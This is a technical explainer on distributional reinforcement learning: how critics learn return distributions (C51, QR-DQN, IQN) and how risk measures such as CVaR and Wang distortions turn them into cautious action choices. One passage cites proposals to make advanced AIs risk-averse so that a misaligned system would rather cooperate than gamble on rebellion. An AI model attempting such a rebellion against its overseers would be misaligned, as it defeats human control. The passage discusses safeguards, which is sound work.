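# Applying Risk Measures at Decision Time with Distributional Value Functions

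## What is the difference between learning cautiously and choosing cautiously?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. Most of its methods aim for the highest average reward, but an average doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary. This variation matters for a boat steering between obstacles, because the route that is fastest on average may sometimes end in a collision.

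Distributional reinforcement learning predicts which total rewards could follow an action and how likely each one is. A system with such a prediction can choose its actions using a risk measure, a formula that reduces a range of outcomes to one number and may give bad outcomes extra weight. The system learns the prediction, but an engineer supplies the formula and can apparently change how careful the system is when it chooses an action, without further training.

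### How an agent learns from reward

The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes a loop between the two. In the simplest version, the agent observes the *state*, meaning the parts of the situation that affect what can happen next, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. The agent acts according to a *policy*, which gives, for every state, an action to take or a probability for each available action.

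A reward scores one step only. The total that the agent collects from some point on is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The return is random because the same action in the same state can lead to higher or lower rewards.

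A *value function* gives the average return that follows a state, or an action in a state. In most problems of interest it can't be calculated, so the agent has to learn it from experience. The *critic* is the neural network that learns to predict returns. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and training adjusts them. After each step, the learning algorithm moves the critic's old prediction a little way towards a *training target*, which is the reward just observed plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. Every prediction also depends on the *continuation policy*, which is how the agent is assumed to act after the present action. For example, the predicted return of a left turn depends on how carefully the car is driven afterwards.

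There are two ways to turn a critic's predictions into behaviour. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes value-based methods, which train a critic and then, in each state, take the action with the highest predicted average return. Murphy calls this an implicit policy. The system doesn't store its choices, but computes each one from the critic's predictions. The other way is to train a policy directly, usually as a second network called the *actor*. In these actor-critic methods, the algorithm uses the critic's predictions to determine in which direction to adjust the actor, and the actor alone then produces the actions.

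Both kinds of method normally train for *expected return*, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This training favours whatever raises the average, regardless of how widely returns vary around it.

It also matters when training stops. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) separates a training phase, in which the algorithm updates the weights, from an execution phase, in which the weights stay frozen and the system only acts. The phases can overlap, as in one hotel revenue-management system in the survey that kept updating its value estimates from realised returns during live use.

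### Safe and Risky

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe always returns 4. Risky has ten equally likely outcomes: one is −10, eight are 6 and one is 8. The mean return of Risky is (−10 + 8 × 6 + 8) / 10 = 4.6, so a *risk-neutral* agent, which considers only the mean return, chooses Risky.

When a critic learns the average payoff of Risky, its training target is simply the payoff, because there is no next state. If its prediction starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way to the target each time, a payoff of 6 raises it to 0.6, and another 6 raises it to 1.14. If −10 comes next, the prediction drops to about 0.03. After many tries it hovers around 4.6, which is the correct average but doesn't show that −10 was one of the payoffs. An action that paid exactly 4.6 every time would end up with the same prediction.

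A *risk-averse* agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, so it may choose Safe. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* that such agents occasionally sacrifice expected value, and here choosing Safe sacrifices 0.6 per decision. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish randomness in the outcomes themselves from uncertainty about one's estimate of them. The spread of Risky comes from randomness in the outcomes, so better knowledge would not remove the choice between the two options. An agent that knew all ten outcomes perfectly would still lose 10 one time in ten if it chose Risky.

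### Four places to put the caution

An engineer who wants the agent to take Safe can intervene at several points, and some of these interventions are harder to undo than others.

A designer can make learning cautious by changing the reward, for example by doubling every loss. The −10 then becomes −20, the mean of Risky falls to 3.6, and an agent that is risk-neutral about the altered rewards chooses Safe. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same. To remove this caution, the designer has to restore the original reward and train the agent further. Restoring the reward has no effect on a system whose weights are frozen.

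The engineer can instead leave the reward alone and change the training objective so that the agent maximises something other than the average return. Udovichenko and colleagues use exponential utility, which scores a return on a curve that flattens as the return grows. On the curve 1 − e^(−0.1x), where x is the return, Safe scores 0.33 and Risky averages 0.24, so the agent chooses Safe. With 0.01 in place of 0.1, the curve is almost straight over this range, and the agent chooses Risky again.

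For a single choice, a risk-averse objective on the return looks like a roundabout way of altering the reward. Over several steps, the two can differ. An agent that loses 10 and then wins 10 back has an undiscounted return of 0, so an objective defined on the return treats the episode as breaking even, while a reward that doubles losses would score it as −10. The two approaches are still closely related. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) studies a family of risk measures that add one variable to the optimisation. Once that variable is fixed, the remaining problem resembles an ordinary expected-return problem with a modified reward. The caution can also be lost in a similar way, if someone restores the average return as the objective and continues training.

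Caution in the reward or the objective affects behaviour only through what the system learns. In a system with an actor, that caution ends up in the actor's weights and can stay there after the cautious training is over. Language models, for example, act directly from their weights. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that character training, which aims to give a model a lasting trait, could make Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse even outside the settings of the training.

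Further training that changes an actor's weights can remove learned caution, even if nobody edits a caution setting. If an actor takes Risky with probability p, its average return is 4 + 0.6p, which rises with p. Expected-return training therefore always pushes a cautious actor towards Risky, though the push may be weak if the actor rarely tries Risky and so gathers little experience of it.

The last option is to put the caution in the **decision rule**, the fixed, untrained step that turns the critic's output into an action. This requires a critic that predicts the whole *return distribution*, including all ten outcomes of Risky, and a system that uses the critic whenever it acts. A rule that compares means compares 4.6 with 4 and selects Risky. With the same critic, a rule that averages only the worst tenth of outcomes compares −10 with 4 and selects Safe. Removing the caution directly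 requires replacing the rule's formula or changing its setting.

Predicting bad outcomes doesn't make an agent cautious unless its choices depend on those predictions. Dabney and colleagues observed in 2018 that the recent distributional systems they reviewed still based their policies entirely on the mean. Learning the spread of returns helped those systems learn faster and score higher, but they still chose as any risk-neutral agent would.

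### What the decision rule seems to offer

Choosing cautiously is attractive partly because it can avoid retraining. An engineer who builds caution into a reward and later wants less of it will normally have to train again. With a distributional critic, changing the formula should be enough, so one trained critic could serve many *risk settings*, meaning choices of risk measure and its severity. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, describe existing robot navigation systems that train risk-neutrally and become cautious only at deployment, without retraining the distributional value function. Some become more cautious as an obstacle gets closer. The paper also notes a drawback, which is that an agent trained under one attitude to risk has had little practice making a series of decisions under another.

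*TRAM* (2024) applies a similar idea to whole policies. It uses a library of risk-neutral policies that are trained once and then frozen. At each step, it scores every policy by its estimated value for the new task minus a penalty for risk, then follows the one with the highest score. The penalty can be added at deployment, which helps when retraining is slow or expensive, or when the operator of a deployed model is not allowed to retrain it. The experiments included grid worlds, a simulated robot arm and language model alignment, and none updated weights at deployment.

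The other attraction of putting caution in the decision rule is that it should last. Training adjusts weights, and a rule such as "average the worst tenth and take the larger number" has none. Later training for average performance drives p upwards in a cautious actor, making it less cautious, but one would expect the rule's caution to survive any amount of such training.

Whether that is true matters beyond robotics because some researchers have proposed risk aversion as a safeguard for advanced AI. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) for training AIs to prefer modest, likely payments to a less likely but enormous gain, so that even a system with the wrong goals would rather cooperate than gamble on a rebellion. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) call risk aversion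 a possible failsafe, but it would be a poor one if it wore off in the next round of training.

There is reason to doubt the decision rule too. Its formula has no weights, but it relies on predictions from a critic that consists almost entirely of weights. Suppose later training leaves the rule unchanged but shifts the critic's prediction for the worst outcome of Risky from −10 to 5. The rule still averages the worst tenth of outcomes, but it now compares 5 with 4 and chooses Risky.

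The risk setting can also affect learning. In the implicit quantile network of Dabney and colleagues, a critic that can predict any chosen quantile of the return distribution, the risk-sensitive rule also selects the next action in the training targets. The setting therefore helps determine which continuation policy the critic learns about, and through it the critic's weights. So the choice between Safe and Risky can depend on the risk formula and its setting, the critic's weights, and, when there are later steps, the policy the critic assumes for them.

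## How does a network learn a whole return distribution?

An ordinary critic outputs one number for each action, and training moves that number towards a target number. A distributional critic needs a target that is a distribution, and a way to describe that distribution with a limited number of outputs. The target comes from an equation that builds the return distribution of one state from those of the next states. The three best-known designs for describing the distribution are C51, QR-DQN and the implicit quantile network (IQN).

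### The distributional Bellman equation

Ordinary critics rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the average return now to the average return one step later:

Q(s, a) = E[R] + γE[Q(S′, A′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the average return after action a in state s, R is the reward, S′ is the next state, A′ is the action that the continuation policy takes there, and E stands for an average. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, take away the averages and keep the random quantities themselves:

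Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return. The small D means that the two sides have the same distribution, just as two fair dice do even though they usually show different numbers. The right-hand side is random because the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on are all random.

Suppose an action called Advance gives a reward of 1 and leads to the earlier choice between Safe and Risky, and γ is 0.9. If the continuation policy takes Risky, the return of Advance is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 with probability 0.1, 6.4 with probability 0.8, and 8.2 with probability 0.1. The equation for means uses only Risky's mean return of 4.6, so it gives 1 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.14 without computing the −8 outcome. If the continuation policy takes Safe, Advance always returns 4.6.

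So the reward shifts the next state's distribution and the discount scales it towards zero. If the next state is random too, the equation mixes the distributions of the possible next states. For example, if half of all attempts at Advance end the episode immediately, the return is 1 with probability 0.5, and the three outcomes above have a combined probability of 0.5.

Bellemare and colleagues trace the idea to operations research in the 1970s and 1980s, long before deep learning. But there was no good way to store the result, because a probability distribution over the real numbers has, informally, infinitely many degrees of freedom, as Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*. A network therefore has to approximate it with a distribution from some simpler family.

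### C51: probabilities on a fixed grid

C51, from a 2017 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the possible returns in advance and learns the probability of each. It modifies DQN, a 2015 network that learned to play Atari games from the screen by predicting each action's mean return. C51 instead outputs 51 numbers per action, one for each point on an evenly spaced grid of returns from −10 to 10. A softmax turns each action's numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

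For each observed step, the algorithm finds the next action with the highest predicted mean and takes that action's 51 probabilities. It moves every grid point z to r + γz, where r is the observed reward. The moved points rarely land on the grid, so the algorithm splits each one's probability between its two neighbours, giving more to the nearer one. With a grid spacing of 0.4, an outcome of 8.2 lies halfway between 8.0 and 8.4, so each gets half the probability. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between this target distribution and its prediction, as in classification with 51 classes.

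When C51 splits the probability at 8.2 between 8.0 and 8.4, it preserves the mean but slightly overestimates the variance, a trade-off that Dabney and colleagues describe in the IQN paper. The edges of the grid matter more for a cautious agent. C51 assigns every return below −10 to the lowest grid point, so no decision rule based on its output can distinguish a loss of 11 from a loss of 1,000.

### QR-DQN: values at fixed levels

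Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turn this arrangement around. Their QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The network outputs N values for each action, each standing for a share 1/N of the probability, and the i-th value estimates the quantile at level

τᵢ = (2i − 1) / 2N

With N = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The values can be any real numbers, so nobody has to guess the range of returns beforehand.

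N determines which bad outcomes the critic can represent. With N = 10, the levels are 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and the correct quantiles of Risky are −10, eight 6s and 8, which match its distribution exactly. With N = 4, the lowest level is 0.125 and all four correct quantiles are 6, so even a perfectly trained critic would represent Risky as a guaranteed return of 6. The experiments used N = 200, which puts 20 values in the worst tenth.

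### The quantile regression loss

A critic for the mean can learn from squared errors, because the number with the smallest average squared distance to a set of targets is their mean. To learn a quantile, the algorithm needs a loss whose minimum lies at that quantile. Let v be the current prediction for level τ, y a target, and u = y − v the error. The *quantile regression loss* is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

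At τ = 0.1, a target above the prediction costs 0.1 per unit of distance, and a target below it costs 0.9. (The prose of the QR-DQN paper has the two weights the wrong way round, but its formula agrees with this one.) Gradient descent therefore pushes v up with strength 0.1 for every target above it and down with strength 0.9 for every target below it. If a share p of the targets lies below v, the average push is

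0.1 × (1 − p) − 0.9 × p = 0.1 − p

The net push on the prediction v is upward when fewer than a tenth of the targets lie below it and downward when more than a tenth do. When exactly a tenth do, the net push is zero because nine weak upward pushes balance each strong downward push. For any other level τ, the same calculation gives a net push of τ − p, where p is the share of targets below v, so the prediction settles where p equals τ.

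The push does not depend on the distance to the target. A target of −1,000 lowers the prediction by the same amount as a target just below it, so the 0.1 quantile reflects how often bad outcomes happen, while lower quantiles capture how bad they are. For Risky, any v between −10 and 6 has exactly a tenth of the outcomes below it. The push at τ = 0.1 is therefore zero throughout this range, and a critic may stop at −9 or at 5 without being wrong. At τ = 0.05, the push in this range is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so v moves down to −10 and the ambiguity disappears.

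### One update by hand

To form its targets, QR-DQN picks the next action a\* with the highest predicted mean and compares each of its N values with each of the N current predictions:

δᵢⱼ = r + γθⱼ(s′, a\*) − θᵢ(s, a)

where θᵢ is the i-th predicted value. That makes N² *pairwise errors* from one observed step.

Suppose N = 5 and the agent has just tried Advance, received a reward of 1 and arrived at the choice between Safe and Risky. Early in training, the critic predicts −5, 6, 6, 6 and 8 for Risky, a mean of 4.2. For Safe, all five predictions are 4. Risky has the higher mean, so the mean-greedy choice is Risky. Multiplying each of its values by 0.9 and adding the reward of 1 gives the five targets, −3.5, 6.4, 6.4, 6.4 and 8.2.

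Let the current predictions for Advance be 0, 2, 5, 7 and 9. The lowest, 0, has one target below it and four above. At level 0.1 the pushes are −0.9 and 4 × 0.1, and their average over the five targets is −0.1. This equals the level minus the share of targets below, as it should. With a learning rate of 0.5, the full update is:

| Level | Old prediction | Share of targets below | Level minus share | New prediction |
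|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 5.15 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 6.95 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 8.95 |

This version is for a table of stored values. In a network, backpropagation turns the same pushes into changes to the weights. All states share these weights, so correcting the prediction for one state also changes the predictions for others. As in DQN, a separate copy of the network, the *target network*, computes the targets.

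The push has the same size whether the prediction is far off or nearly right, and the QR-DQN team suspected that this would hamper a neural network. Their remedy was to replace |u| with the *Huber loss*:

L(u) = ½u² if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − ½κ) otherwise

The weights τ and 1 − τ stay the same, but within a distance κ of the target, the push is now proportional to the error. (The IQN paper also divides by κ, which makes no difference at the usual κ = 1.) In the example, the prediction of 7 is only 0.6 above three of its targets, so each of their pushes shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18, and the average push shrinks from −0.1 to −0.028. As a result, the loss is no longer minimised exactly at the quantile. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the reasons why learned distributions can collapse towards their mean.

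### IQN: the level as an input

QR-DQN estimates the return only at the quantile levels its designers chose. The implicit quantile network takes the level τ as an input alongside the state and outputs the return at that level for every action. The precision of the distribution therefore depends on the size of the network and the amount of training rather than on the number of outputs.

A single number between 0 and 1 is a poor input for a network, and a simple linear encoding of it did badly in early experiments by Dabney and colleagues. They expand τ into 64 cosines and let the network learn how to combine them:

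φⱼ(τ) = ReLU(Σᵢ cos(πiτ)wᵢⱼ + bⱼ), with i from 0 to 63

Here, w and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The slow cosines separate distant levels, and the fast ones separate nearby levels. Between τ = 0.10 and τ = 0.11, the cosine for i = 1 only moves from 0.951 to 0.941, but the one for i = 50 moves from −1 to 0.

The encoding has one entry for each feature the network uses to describe the state, and IQN multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For example, features of (2, 0, 5) and an encoding of (1, 3, 0.5) give (2, 0, 2.5). The remaining layers turn this product into one return per action. There are few of these layers, so the designers used multiplication to make the level and the state interact early. Joining the two lists end to end also worked, and most of the variants they tried beat QR-DQN on a set of six games.

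IQN draws its levels at random, and three sample numbers control how many:

- **N** is the number of levels at which the network predicts the return of the action just taken. Each is a separate quantile-fitting problem, as Zhang and colleagues show.
- **N′** is the number of levels drawn for the next state to form the targets, so one step yields N × N′ pairwise errors.
- **K** is the number of levels whose returns the agent averages to score an action, both when it acts and when it picks the next action for the targets. The paper uses K = 32 throughout.

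Larger values of N sped up early learning. N′ also had its main effect early, although the team had expected it to matter mostly late in training. Setting N = N′ = 8 was enough for most of the long-run benefit.

In an informal check, K hardly affected results, but an average of 32 random draws is still rough. Even if an IQN had learned Risky's return distribution perfectly, each draw would have a 0.1 probability of being −10. If five or more of the 32 draws are −10, the estimated mean nearly always falls below 4 and the agent takes Safe. This happens about one time in five, even though nothing in the system is risk-averse. Using 32 evenly spaced levels instead would avoid this problem, giving an estimate of about 4.69, close to the true 4.6.

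The loss doesn't force the predicted quantiles into order, so a network can output a 0.2 quantile that is lower than its 0.1 quantile. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) is one attempt to design a network that prevents this.

### What has been proved about convergence

The main results use the *Wasserstein distance*, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile and, in its simplest form, averages the gaps. Between Safe and Risky, the gap is 14 for the worst tenth, 2 for the next eight tenths and 4 for the best tenth, so the distance is 1.4 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 3.4.

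Suppose two critics' return distributions for the next state differ by this distance, 3.4, and both critics apply the distributional Bellman equation with the same fixed policy. Adding the same reward leaves the gap at 3.4, and discounting by 0.9 shrinks it to 3.06. Mixing over random next states can't raise it above the largest gap among them. Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a fixed policy, each application of the equation multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance over all states and actions by at most γ. An operation that shrinks distances this way is called a *contraction*. With γ = 0.9, less than a tenth of the initial error remains after 22 rounds, and the true return distribution is the only one the equation leaves unchanged. The result depends on the choice of distance, because the same operation is not a contraction in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which C51's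 loss is based on.

That proof concerns exact distributions, but algorithms store approximate ones. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues showed that the Bellman step followed by rounding to N quantiles still contracts if distance is measured by the largest gap at any level instead of the average gap. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for grid-based algorithms like C51 that learn from samples. In 2023, Rowland, Munos and colleagues proved that quantile updates converge with probability 1, though possibly to one of several resting points. The flat stretch between −10 and 6 is a simple way for several resting points to arise. All these results assume a fixed policy, and the 2023 proof also assumes a finite number of states with separately stored values, so it doesn't cover a neural network playing from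 a screen.

Learning to act well, called *control*, is harder because the greedy policy changes whenever the predictions do. Bellemare and colleagues proved that in mean-greedy control, the predicted means still converge quickly to the best achievable values, but the distributions may not converge.

"A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" gives a small example without discounting. From the first state the agent always moves to a second, where one action pays 0 and the other is a gamble with a slightly positive average. Suppose the gamble pays 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, and the critic's only error is to predict both outcomes 0.02 too low. The gamble's predicted mean is then −0.01, so the greedy choice switches to the sure 0, and the next update predicts a certain 0 for the first state. The true return there is 1.01 or −0.99, which is a Wasserstein distance of 1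 from the prediction. One update has made the error fifty times as large, although the predicted mean at the first state is off by only 0.01.

If the gamble pays exactly 1 or −1, the two actions tie. Some tie-breaking rules then make the prediction for the first state alternate forever between a certain 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1. A mean-greedy agent loses nothing, since the average is 0 either way. But a cautious decision rule that uses the same critic and scores the state by its worst outcome would give it 0 after one update and −1 after the next.

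The trouble comes from ties between policies whose returns have equal means but different spreads. The convergence theorem for control in the standard textbook, Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), assumes that only one policy is optimal and that the algorithm stores a separate entry for each state, as *Provable Distributional Value Iteration under Partial Observability* (2025) notes. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) instead make the optimal policy unique by penalising policies for straying from a fixed reference policy. They prove that the return distributions then converge, and that reducing the penalty in a particular way brings them close to the return distribution of a policy that is optimal for the original problem. If the reference policy picks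 actions uniformly at random, this optimal policy chooses equally among all the optimal actions, so in the tied example it would take the gamble half of the time. The theory does not yet give the size of penalty needed for a chosen accuracy.

Even that result is about agents that maximize the mean return. The IQN paper left open whether any convergence result for control extends to policies that choose actions by a risk measure. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that a version of the method works for some objectives other than the mean that meet certain technical conditions, even where the update isn't a contraction.

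### The Atari results and current uses

Distributional critics became popular because of game scores. The Atari-57 benchmark consists of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, and it rescales each score so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference player. Dabney and colleagues published this comparison in 2018:

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 228% | 1 |
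| C51 | 178% | 701% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 193% | 864% | 3 |
| IQN | 218% | 1019% | 5 |
| Rainbow | 230% | 1189% | 2 |

Rainbow combines C51 with several unrelated improvements, so IQN came close to it with a much simpler method. The differences between neighbouring rows are somewhat uncertain because there were so few runs. The original QR-DQN paper reported a median of 211% for QR-DQN, which would put it almost level with IQN.

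All of these agents chose the action with the highest estimated mean return, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the learned lower quantiles are right. Such an agent can score highly even if its estimates of the tails are badly wrong, as long as the errors don't change which action has the highest estimated mean.

It is not fully clear why the distribution helps such an agent. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that it gives the network a richer set of predictions to learn, and that it keeps losing and surviving outcomes separate instead of averaging them into a return that never occurs. In Space Invaders, for instance, C51 assigned a large probability to a return of 0 for actions that released the laser too early. The IQN team tested the first idea by setting N and N′ to 1, so that the network had no more errors to learn from at each step than DQN. They expected most of the advantage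 to vanish, but the long-run score on the six test games was still about three times DQN's, so the number of simultaneous predictions can't be the whole explanation.

By 2022, quantile-based critics had been part of systems for steering stratospheric balloons, handling objects with robots, discovering algorithms and racing simulated cars. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have used distributional critics for general-purpose learning and for managing risk. *Plasticine* (2025), a software framework for studying how networks keep their ability to learn, describes C51 in its documentation of reinforcement learning methods. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates a policy's return distribution from data collected by a different policy, so an engineer can examine the policy's bad outcomes before running it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026)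 applies the distributional Bellman equation to costs in an actor-critic method for safe control.

IQN is now common where a machine could damage itself or its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues give autonomous boats and four-legged robots as examples, and they test their own variant on risk-sensitive navigation and Atari. IQN is attractive partly because the level τ is an input, so an engineer can estimate the average of the worst tenth of returns by drawing values of τ between 0 and 0.1 and averaging the network's predictions.

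## How does a risk measure become a choice of action?

IQN estimates each action's mean return by drawing quantile levels τ uniformly and averaging the critic's predicted returns at those levels. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. A cautious rule can average in the same way but use lower levels.

The function that picks those levels is a *distortion*, β. It never decreases, and it maps each uniformly drawn τ to the level that the rule actually reads. If q(u) is an action's predicted quantile at level u, the action's score is

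score = E[q(β(τ))], with τ uniform between 0 and 1

A score of this kind is a *distortion risk measure*. When β(τ) = τ, the score is the mean. If β(τ) is never above τ, each draw gives an outcome no better than the one at τ, so the score can't exceed the mean.

### CVaR of Safe and Risky

For CVaR at level η, the distortion is β(τ) = ητ. At η = 0.2, a draw of τ = 0.5 maps to quantile level 0.1, and a draw of τ = 1 maps to 0.2. No draw maps to a level above 0.2, so the rule averages only the worst fifth of outcomes.

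Risky's quantiles are −10 up to level 0.1, then 6 up to level 0.9, and 8 above that. Half of its worst fifth is therefore −10 and the other half is 6, which gives a CVaR of −2. For any η between 0.1 and 0.9, the calculation is

CVaR = (0.1 × (−10) + (η − 0.1) × 6) / η = 6 − 1.6/η

Safe scores 4 at every level, because all of its quantiles are 4.

| η | CVaR of Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | Risky |
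| 0.9 | 4.22 | Risky |
| 0.8 | 4 | tie |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | Safe |
| 0.2 | −2 | Safe |
| 0.1 | −10 | Safe |

The choice switches to Safe as soon as η drops below 0.8. The rows share the same critic and differ only in the rule, which in IQN, as Rawat notes, means they differ only in how τ is sampled.

The noise from IQN's 32 random draws matters most near the switching point. At η = 0.9, Risky's exact score is higher than Safe's, but its estimate from 32 draws is higher only about half the time. At η = 0.2, about 16 of the 32 draws should land on −10, and Risky can beat Safe only if three or fewer do, which almost never happens.

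Because CVaR ignores the upper quantiles, it can reject an action with very large potential gains. If all eight of Risky's 6s became 600s, its CVaR at 0.1 would still be −10 and the agent would still choose Safe. Zhang and colleagues object to CVaR in robot navigation partly for this reason. Their variant of IQN assigns weights to a fixed set of quantile levels, and at deployment it scores each action using the least favourable of a set of plausible weightings.

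A simpler remedy is to blend the two scores. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) take a weighted sum, with weight α on the mean and 1 − α on a measure of the bad tail, such as CVaR. With α = 0.75 and CVaR at level 0.2, Risky scores 0.75 × 4.6 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.95, so the agent still chooses Safe. With the 600s, it would choose Risky.

Their formula for CVaR, though, averages all outcomes no better than the η quantile. This equals the average of the worst share η when the distribution is continuous, but Risky is discrete. Its 0.2 quantile is 6, and nine of its ten outcomes are no better than 6, so the formula averages nine tenths of the distribution instead of the worst fifth. The result is 4.22 instead of −2, so an agent using this formula on its own at level 0.2 would choose Risky.

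### Levels and weights

The same score can also be written as a weighted average of quantiles. The rule reads a level no higher than u whenever τ is at most β⁻¹(u), where β⁻¹ is the inverse of β. So the total weight on the worst share u of outcomes is

w(u) = β⁻¹(u)

and the score is the integral of q(u) against dw(u). For CVaR, w(u) is u/η up to level η and 1 from there on. At η = 0.2, this gives weight 0.5 to Risky's worst tenth, 0.5 to its 6s and nothing to the 8, which again makes −2.

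In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues define the score by reading quantiles at β(τ), as here, but then equate it with an integral against dβ, which is a different quantity. With β(τ) = 0.2τ, the integral is 0.2 times the mean, or 0.92 for Risky and 0.8 for Safe. The integral multiplies every action's mean by the same η, so an agent that used it would be risk-neutral at every setting of η. The paper's sampling procedure for CVaR, which draws τ between 0 and η, is correct.

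*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) has a mismatch in the other direction. It also describes reading quantiles at β(τ), but the function it gives for CVaR is min(τ/η, 1), which is the weight curve w. That function works in the paper's integral, but not as a rule for which levels to read. At η = 0.2, it would spread a fifth of the draws over the whole distribution and send the other four fifths to the very top. Risky would then score 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.32, and a setting meant for caution would produce risk-seeking choices.

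Both ways of writing the score are valid as long as they aren't mixed. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies its distortion function to the cumulative probabilities, so that function corresponds to w. Below, β always means the level that the rule uses.

### Wang, power and prospect-theory distortions

Dabney and colleagues list three other distortions. The one named after Shaun Wang, who proposed it for pricing financial and insurance risks, is

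β(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. It converts τ to a position on the bell curve, shifts it by η, and converts it back. A negative η shifts it towards the bad outcomes, so it makes the rule risk-averse.

The power distortion is

β(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+|η|)) for η < 0, and τ^(1/(1+|η|)) for η ≥ 0

Negative values of η are again risk-averse. At η = −2, the weight curve is w(u) = 1 − (1 − u)³, the probability that the worst of three independent tries falls in the worst fraction u of returns. The score is therefore the average return from trying the action three times and keeping the worst result. At η = +2, the score is the average when the best of the three is kept instead.

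The last formula comes from cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge gambles:

β(τ) = τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η)

The IQN team set η to 0.71, the value that an earlier study had found to match human subjects best.

Applied to Risky, the rules distribute their weight as follows:

| Rule | η | Weight on −10 | Weight on 6 | Weight on 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
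| Mean | – | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 4.6 |
| CVaR | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Wang | −1 | 0.389 | 0.600 | 0.011 | −0.2 |
| Power | −2 | 0.271 | 0.728 | 0.001 | 1.7 |
| Prospect theory | 0.71 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.030 | 5.3 |

The cautious rules differ most in how much weight they give very rare disasters. CVaR at 0.2 multiplies the weight of every outcome in the worst fifth by 5, however bad the outcome is. The power rule at −2 multiplies the weight of the very worst outcomes by at most 3, and its emphasis fades gradually towards the middle. Wang's rule at η = −1 multiplies the weight of the worst one-in-a-million outcome by about 87, and the factor grows without limit as outcomes get rarer. Wang's rule also gives the best outcomes a little weight, while CVaR gives them none. An engineer worried about a very rare disaster might therefore prefer Wang's rule, although its results depend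 heavily on the part of the distribution for which the critic had the fewest training examples.

The prospect-theory row looks odd because the formula describes people who give *too much* weight to rare extremes. Used as a weight curve, the formula does overweight them. The worst tenth gets 0.17 and the best tenth 0.21, Risky scores about 3.8, and the choice is Safe. Used as β, it instead moves the levels towards the middle and cuts the weight of the −10 by more than half, so Risky looks better than its mean. Dabney and colleagues say that their version reduces the impact of the tails, so despite its name it is not a model of human caution.

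Mixing conventions for the Wang formula can also reverse the agent's attitude to risk. *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (2021), which trains buses to hold at stops so that they don't bunch up, weights the quantiles by the slope of this formula, so positive settings are risk-averse. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) also treats positive values as risk-averse. If an engineer copied a setting of +1 from that paper into an IQN, Risky would score 6.6.

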